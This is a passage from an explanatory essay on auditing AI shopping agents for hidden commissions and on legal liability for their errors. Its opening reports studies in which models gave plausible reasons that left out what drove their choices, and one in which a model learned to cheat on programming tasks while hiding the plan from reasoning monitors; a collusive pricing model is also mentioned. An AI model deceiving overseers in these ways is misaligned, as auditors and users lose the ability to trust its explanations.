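The agent's explanation of its choice is the least reliable part of the record. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

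A commission could work like one of those hints, changing the agent's choice while the agent writes, truthfully, that Model B is quieter. The AI models in both experiments are old, and current ones may explain themselves better, but the most collusive model in the pricing experiments described earlier also explained itself unreliably.

The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping, because a note that it should favour B since B's seller pays is strong evidence against the provider. An innocent explanation, such as B being quieter, is only weak evidence in the provider's favour, but an auditor can test it. The auditor runs the purchase again with the noise ratings swapped, and if the agent still picks B, noise wasn't the reason.

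Providers should not train their models to give reasons that look innocent. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model eventually learned to cheat without writing the plan down.

### Three ways to audit

Inspecting records costs less per purchase than any other kind of audit. An auditor can search millions of deals for patterns, such as a dealer whose sales rise in the month it starts paying. But the audited company writes the logs, and the advertising studies show how much an audit depends on who agrees to supply them. Even accurate logs from one company may not reveal collusion between several.

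Auditors can make test purchases without anyone's permission. In the 1990s, Ayres and Siegelman sent trained testers to car dealers around Chicago to bargain from the same script. In more than 300 paired tests, dealers quoted white men significantly lower prices than they quoted women and Black testers. No dealer's records would have shown this, because each customer saw only one price. Someone testing agents could invent a buyer with an illness, open a small test shop, and see whether the buyer's agent mentions the illness there.

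However, an outsider can't switch off a commission, so they can't run the paired test properly. Agents also adapt to their users, so a new account with no history may not be treated as a real customer would be. A company that recognises the tester can also behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did by installing software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected an emissions test.

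In a joint trial, several providers and sellers put their agents into a closed market where the organiser sets everyone's walk-away price. The organiser sees both sides of every conversation, so it can measure how much of the surplus each buyer got and which secrets the agents leaked. It can also turn commissions on and off, or check whether three sellers' agents stop undercutting each other. Anthropic and OpenAI made a modest start on this kind of cooperation in 2025, when each tested the other's public models for unsafe behaviour, but they did not test bargaining.

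Everyone in a joint trial knows it is a test, so a firm could enter a better-behaved agent than the one it sells. The organiser should therefore access the agents through the same interface that customers use. Competing sellers shouldn't run such a trial among themselves, because they would learn how their rivals set prices.

These methods work best together. A tester who buys a refrigerator through an agent knows what the agent was told, what it disclosed and what it paid. An auditor can compare this with the provider's log of the purchase to check whether the log is accurate, which gives some reason to trust, or distrust, the millions of entries that nobody tested.

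### How many tests are enough

Suppose a provider steers 5% of its deals. A single test misses the steering with probability 0.95, and 60 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The chance of catching at least one steered deal is therefore

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the provider steers only 1% of its deals, the same confidence takes 299 tests.

This assumes that the tester recognises a steered deal when she sees one. If she recognises only half of them, 60 tests have a 78% chance of success, and she needs 119 to get back to 95%. The tests also have to be independent. Suppose 5% of dealers pay the provider, and the agent steers only towards those. Ten purchases from each of six dealers make 60 tests but sample only six dealers, and the chance that any of them pays is about 26%. One purchase from each of 60 dealers would be much more likely to include a dealer that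 pays.

Sixty clean tests make it unlikely that the provider steers more than about 5% of deals, but for a provider with a million purchases a month, that could still mean tens of thousands of steered purchases. One bad purchase doesn't prove steering, because agents also make honest mistakes. To tell steering from mistakes with the paired commission test, an auditor needs about 92 pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as in the invented example, and about 218 if it is half as large.

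In most of the 60 refrigerator tests, testers can stop at the approval screen, which already shows the choice. They need to pay only in the few tests that examine delivery and refunds.

### Who can demand the records

No current law seems to require the provider of an ordinary shopping agent to keep the seven-part record. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. That class includes systems that price life and health insurance, so an insurer's agent might fall under it, but an appliance dealer's wouldn't. The rules for American stockbrokers are a closer model for what agent providers could face. Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years and publish regular reports on the payments they receive for sending customers' orders to particular trading firms.

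The woman can demand some of the record herself. Under EU data protection law, both the provider and the dealer must normally give her a copy of her personal data within a month. The copy should include the messages about her, but probably not the commission, which is information about the provider. Californians have a similar right, but many other Americans don't.

The FTC and EU consumer authorities can compel companies to produce documents in an investigation, and the EU authorities can also make test purchases under a cover identity. The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators, and in some cases approved researchers, demand data from the largest online platforms, but it isn't settled how far the act covers personal agents. Independent testers such as consumer groups have no general right to a provider's logs. A law requiring audits, which the Open Markets Institute recommends, would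 need to specify who gets access, or it could end up like the advertisers' contracts.

### Cost, secrets and who pays the auditor

Logging is cheap relative to the purchases agents make, though companies will object that records and audits cost too much. A refrigerator costs hundreds of dollars, and buying one through an agent produces a few pages of text. Cost was a serious problem in advertising, where an average ad costs less than half a cent in ANA's early 2026 figures. PwC's first study cost many times what the 15 advertisers contributed, and its team went through 2.2 billion lines of data. The fixed cost of a yearly audit could still hurt a small agent provider that competes with Meta, so it would make sense to tie the number of tests to the number of purchases.

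Trade secrets are a better objection. A provider's instructions to its agent have commercial value, and a dealer's lowest acceptable price deserves protection for the same reason as the woman's limit. An auditor can examine both in confidence and publish only the result. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, after a phone company in Austria refused a contract to an applicant because of an automated credit check. The court held that the applicant was entitled to a real explanation, and that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Providers could avoid the advertisers' permission problem by requiring every seller that pays them to consent to audits.

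The last objection is that auditors tend to please whoever pays them. The advertising studies had less of this problem because buyers who wanted to find waste commissioned them. But ANA's report used figures from a platform whose services it also recommends to advertisers, and ANA is a founding board member of the industry body under which that platform operates. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for their own yearly audits. It bars auditors from selling them related services in the year before or after the audit, and from accepting fees that depend on the result, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

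There is good evidence that this choice matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

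The same arrangement would suit shopping agents. Providers would pay into a common fund, a regulator would assign the auditors, and test purchases would serve as the second reading. If agents made 100 million purchases a year, a one-cent fee on each would raise $1 million a year.

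## Deciding who pays when something goes wrong

An audit can show the woman what her agent did, but it doesn't return her money. Suppose her agent paid $980 for a refrigerator when she had set a limit of $900, or it mentioned her insulin and the dealer sold that information, or it chose a worse refrigerator because the seller paid the agent provider a commission. She can't sue the agent, because software has no legal personality. As Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains, liability has to fall on a person or a company.

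| Incident | Claim against the provider | Claim against the seller | Claim against the payment firm | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $980 paid, $900 limit | Broken contract, or a careless service | Usually none, unless the dealer knew the limit | A refund, if the payment was unauthorised | The limit, the total, and that a suitable model cost $900 or less |
| Insulin disclosed and sold | Data protection claim in the EU and UK, weak in most of the US | Strong in the EU and UK, possible in a few American states | None, because it never saw the message | Who passed the fact on, and what harm followed |
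| Worse refrigerator, hidden commission | Unfair practice, or disloyalty if the provider owes her loyalty | Possible if it knowingly paid for disloyalty or misdescribed the product | Usually none, because she authorised the payment | The commission, that nobody told her, and usually that it changed the choice |

### Whether she has to honour the purchase

American law on automated contracts is older than AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs make a contract even if no human looked at the terms. Under its official comments, a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. The act also lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with a shop's software, such as ordering 11 of something instead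 of one, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by her own software.

Traditional agency law might help her slightly more. A human agent who ignores a limit still binds the principal if the principal gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American case law, treats programs as instruments, not agents, though a court could apply the same test by analogy. She would probably still lose, because she sent the agent shopping with a working card and the dealer did not know her limit. Keeping the limit secret protects her in bargaining but prevents her from using it as a defence. She would have a better case if she had signed a mandate for two models and the agent had bought a different one, because the dealer could have seen the mismatch.

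In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting that includes a similar test. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that this person could not reasonably have expected it. This exception would cover an order for 90 refrigerators but not an extra $80. The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

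Courts have upheld automated deals even when a fault distorted the price. In a case that Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so, because the person who programmed the winning side's software had not known that the other side would be mistaken.

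EU law mostly leaves it to national law to decide how contracts are formed, but the question matters less there because consumers have the right to cancel online purchases within 14 days, as they do in Britain. If the woman finds an equally good refrigerator for $900 and pays $60 to send back the first one, she ends up $20 better off.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

Payment firms generally have to refund unauthorised payments. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if a relative or co-worker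 she gave access to takes more than she allowed.

An agent that overspends looks a lot like that relative, and the woman did receive a refrigerator for her money. A credit card would protect her little better. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. The result should be different if a thief hijacks the agent and buys himself a laptop, since she never gave the thief access. Both rules refer to a "person", and no court seems to have decided how that applies to an AI agent.

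In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require consent "in the form, and in accordance with the procedure, agreed" between the payer and her payment provider. Her arrangement with her bank therefore matters more than her instructions to her agent. If she set the $900 limit only in a chat with the agent, and the bank had agreed to accept the agent's payments, the $980 payment was probably authorised.

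If she had registered the limit with the payment company, for example in a mandate, she never consented to the $980 payment. Regulation 76, which covers payment providers' liability for unauthorised transactions, then requires the company to refund the whole $980, not just the excess over her limit. She would still owe the dealer for the refrigerator if the contract stands.

EU law is similar, because the British rules implement an EU directive. Under both, the payment company has to show that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the customer's card details isn't necessarily enough. But a grossly negligent customer can lose her protection. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent and liability interact with the payer's duty to follow the card issuer's terms. A bank might argue that the customer broke those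 terms by giving the agent her password.

Another European rule may fit her case better. If a payer authorises a payment through the merchant without specifying the exact amount, and the total is more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks. It suits bills such as car rentals, where the final amount isn't known in advance. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on an AI agent, and a bank could argue that the agent had accepted the exact total.

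British authorities are considering rule changes. HM Treasury asks in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) whether the rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments need updating for agents, and notes that the EU has provisionally agreed on its own new payment rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, had already indicated in March that it might change its rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). Banks want clarity too, and Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of them warned that agents could outpace consumer protections. Banks have a financial interest in what the rules say, since they would pay many of the refunds.

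### Recovering the extra $80

The woman's claim against the provider starts with the contract. If its app let her set a spending limit and the agent ignored it, the provider probably broke a promise. She has to prove that she set the limit, which is easier with a signed mandate than with a remark in a chat. She also has to show a loss. If every refrigerator that fits her kitchen costs $980, the provider can argue that she got what she paid for. She needs evidence of a suitable model at $900 or less, which is most likely to be in the agent's record of the offers it rejected.

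American providers can disclaim much of this liability in their terms. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly when the parties have a contract. European consumers can't sign away as much. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and traders can't exclude that duty. If a user chose the agent because the provider said it always asks before spending, that statement can become part of the contract.

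An EU directive from 2019 requires digital services to work as promised, even when the user provides personal data instead of paying. For a continuing service, the provider must prove that the service did. But the directive leaves damages to national law, so her right to the $80 may depend on her country.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's competition authority, the CMA, holds a business responsible for its agent just as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. This applies to dealers as well as providers. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, ordering Air Canada to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

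CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) uses the example of a personal shopping agent and lists liability for acting outside the customer's instructions as a possible safeguard. This is advice on good practice and doesn't give the customer a new right to sue. In October the CMA, the FCA, the data protection authority (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. In November they wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026).

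### Paying for the lost secret

If the dealer is in the EU or the UK, it is the easiest company to claim against over the insulin, because it sold health data without her explicit consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent, she can claim compensation for financial loss and distress. She has to prove that the company broke the rules, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused it. The company can then avoid liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

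Her claim against the provider depends partly on whether the provider is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that controllers typically have primary liability, but that a processor may become liable as a controller if it exceeds its authority. A provider that decides what its agent reads and remembers would struggle to argue that it is only a processor. In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO took the view that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy.

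The sums are small unless the disclosure causes further harm. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of one's data can be harm in itself, and suggested about €100 for a Facebook user whose details had leaked. In 2025, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man whose IP address the European Commission had sent to the United States. If the woman pays more for life insurance, her claim could be much larger, but she has to show that the fact passed from the dealer to the insurer.

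In most of the United States, she would have a harder time. The federal health privacy law covers doctors, health insurers and their contractors, but not appliance dealers. The traditional claim for publicising private facts normally requires that many people learned them. Washington State's health data law lets individuals sue, but only for an injury to their business or property. A higher insurance premium should qualify, but distress wouldn't.

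Federal courts also require concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Supreme Court let only those people claim damages for the false flags. The woman's information also reached other companies, which helps her.

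### Taking back the commission

The provider earned a commission on the refrigerator, but the refrigerator works, the dealer delivered it, and the buyer authorised the payment. To claim compensation, she first has to find out about the commission and then, in most cases, prove that it changed the agent's choice.

It can be difficult to prove that a commission caused a particular purchase. In the invented paired test, a $63.20 commission raised purchases of Model B, which cost $140 more than Model A, from 6 in 100 to 16. The chance that the commission caused a random buyer of B to choose it is therefore about 10 in 16, or 62.5%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so she might win if the court accepts statistics as proof. If the commission had caused only 5 extra purchases, for a total of 11, the chance would be about 45%, and every buyer could lose her case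 even though the provider had certainly steered some of them.

A duty of loyalty would avoid this problem. An adviser with such a duty, known as a fiduciary, has to hand over secret profits even if the client can't prove a loss. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a firm that had taken €10 million from the seller of a Monte Carlo hotel while negotiating the purchase for its clients, and held that the clients were entitled to the money.

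It isn't clear that an agent provider owes this duty. In August 2025 the same court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commissions from the lenders were not fiduciaries. The dealers were obviously pursuing their own interest in selling cars. A company that markets a "personal agent" seems closer to the hotel negotiator, at least if it doesn't run a shop itself, but its terms may deny any duty of loyalty. One of the car buyers still won under consumer credit law, because the large hidden commission made the relationship unfair.

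Consumer law offers another route. EU law bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, though a single recommendation from an agent might not count as search results. The CMA expects a comparison service that uses an agent to disclose its links with suppliers. It also says an agent's steering of consumers is likely to be unlawful if it harms their economic interests.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

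A new EU directive comes close to covering all this but leaves out the losses in all three incidents. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

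But the directive compensates only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes purely economic loss and privacy infringements as grounds for liability, although people can still claim for them under other laws. The woman can't use the directive to recover the $80 or the $140, or to get compensation for the sale of her secret.

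She could use it if a defect made the agent book delivery for the wrong week and her insulin spoiled, since the insulin is her property. If she became ill from using the spoiled insulin, the claim would be much more serious. The old directive's €500 threshold for property damage is gone, so a small claim is possible.

Timing could cause disputes over which rules apply. OpenAI opened Dots to more Europeans a week before the cut-off date. A version released before that date may fall under the old rules, but a substantial later update would probably count as a new product.

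The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Britain's strict liability law dates from 1987 and generally covers software only when it is part of a physical product. American product liability law seldom compensates for purely financial loss.

### Four ways to divide the losses

Lawmakers could leave the loss with the user, who chose the agent and set its task. Dealers also need to know that an agent's acceptance is final. Otherwise, a user could try to get out of any purchase she regretted by blaming her agent. But she can't inspect or repair the model, and she delegated the task so that she wouldn't have to watch it being done. It seems fair to hold her to the contract with an innocent dealer, though that doesn't settle whether the provider should reimburse her.

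Under negligence, the provider pays only if it was careless, so a provider that tests its agent properly has some protection. English law works roughly this way where no contract decides the matter. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, concluded in July that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

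Negligence works poorly for an $80 loss because the woman would have to show what a careful provider would have done differently, and an hour of an expert's time might cost more than she could win.

Under strict liability, the provider pays whenever its agent exceeds a recorded limit, and the user doesn't have to prove that the provider was careless. The provider sees errors across all its users, can correct them, and can spread the remaining cost over every purchase. But liability shouldn't extend to every disappointing purchase, because providers might then refuse useful tasks, raise prices, or ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

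The law firm Ashfords argues in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that treating every technically permitted payment as the user's risk would undermine trust, while blaming the provider for every unexpected result could make automation uneconomic. Its hard cases include an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. A narrow rule avoids some of this difficulty, because software can determine whether $980 is more than $900 but not whether a refrigerator was a sensible choice.

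A fiduciary duty deals best with the commission, because it makes disloyalty unprofitable. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law to analyse AI agents' problems of loyalty and authority, but doubts that the usual monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and wants them to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

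The duty is less useful for honest mistakes, since an agent can be loyal and still misread a total. Fiduciaries can also usually accept a commission if the client consents after full disclosure. A provider would try to get that consent in terms few users read, so the duty would need a rule against blanket consent.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Suppose agents overspend by $80 once in every 500 purchases. The average loss is $80 / 500, or 16 cents per purchase, so a precaution that prevents all these errors is worth taking if it costs less than that. The costs below are assumptions.

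| Party | Precaution | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User | Spend 30 seconds checking each total, with her time worth $20 an hour | About 17 cents |
| Provider | Run a check in code, at $1 million a year for 100 million purchases | 1 cent |
| Seller | Make every customer confirm, and lose one sale in 1,000 that would have earned $190 | 19 cents |
| Payment firm | Refuse totals above a registered limit | Perhaps 1 cent, if it knows the limit |

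On these figures, it isn't worth the woman's time to check, and the provider should pay for the errors because it can prevent them for a sixteenth of what they cost. The payment firm can prevent them just as cheaply, but only if someone tells it the limit. The provider also learns about the errors faster, because a user who makes two purchases a month would see one about every 21 years, while a provider that handles a million purchases a month would see 2,000 a month. If it had to refund them all, it would pay $160,000 a month until it fixed the problem.

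The dealer has the $80, and for society as a whole, most of an overpayment like this is a transfer rather than a loss. But if dealers could keep whatever confused agents paid them, they would have a reason to confuse agents.

The cheapest avoider depends on what went wrong. If the woman tells her agent that the gap is 72 centimetres when it is 70, she is the cheapest avoider, because she has the tape measure. The provider can most cheaply keep her agent from mentioning the insulin, but only the dealer can decide not to sell that information. In the commission case, the $63.20 a sale that the provider would lose by preventing the harm shouldn't count as a cost of prevention, though the provider would argue that it should, because that money is its profit from the disloyalty.

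### Losses too small to sue over

Almost nobody will sue for $80, so when a company takes small amounts from millions of people, each of them may sensibly do nothing and the company keeps the money. Class actions address this by combining the claims, but in the United States a company can often block them with terms that require individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces the courts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld such a clause against a couple who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free.

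Claimants' lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of demands at once, which puts pressure on the company because it usually pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after receiving more than 75,000 such demands. Agents could make mass filing much easier by preparing the forms, although an agent might help less when its own provider is the defendant.

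In the UK, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less, but group claims are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, because each user would have had to prove individual damage. EU law now lets approved consumer organisations seek compensation for many people at once, including for unfair practices and data protection violations. Each country decides whether people have to sign up first.

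Regulators can act without a lawsuit. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and may make it compensate customers. After the ruling on car loans, the FCA proposed a compensation scheme in October 2025 for about 14 million loans, with an average payment of around £700. Customers of British payment firms can also take disputes to a free ombudsman, but that system may not cover a provider that only builds the agent. The FCA plans to review the boundary of what it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

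A 2021 US Supreme Court decision reduced the FTC's power to obtain refunds, but the agency can still obtain them under some laws. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds over how it had signed people up for Prime, its subscription service. Many customers received up to $51 without filing a claim.

Automatic refunds would suit overspending particularly well. When the signed total exceeds the signed limit, the provider's software can return the difference without the user having to complain. British broadband companies in a scheme set up by Ofcom already pay customers a fixed sum automatically for a missed engineer's appointment. The provider would need to check that the user hadn't approved the higher price later, or people would claim refunds for purchases they wanted.

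Refunds for steering would have to be based on averages. In the invented test, nobody can say for certain which 10 of the 16 buyers of Model B the agent steered. A regulator could make the provider pay each of the 16 buyers $87.50, an equal share of the $1,400 that steering cost users. Some would get more than they lost and others less, but the provider would pay for the whole loss.
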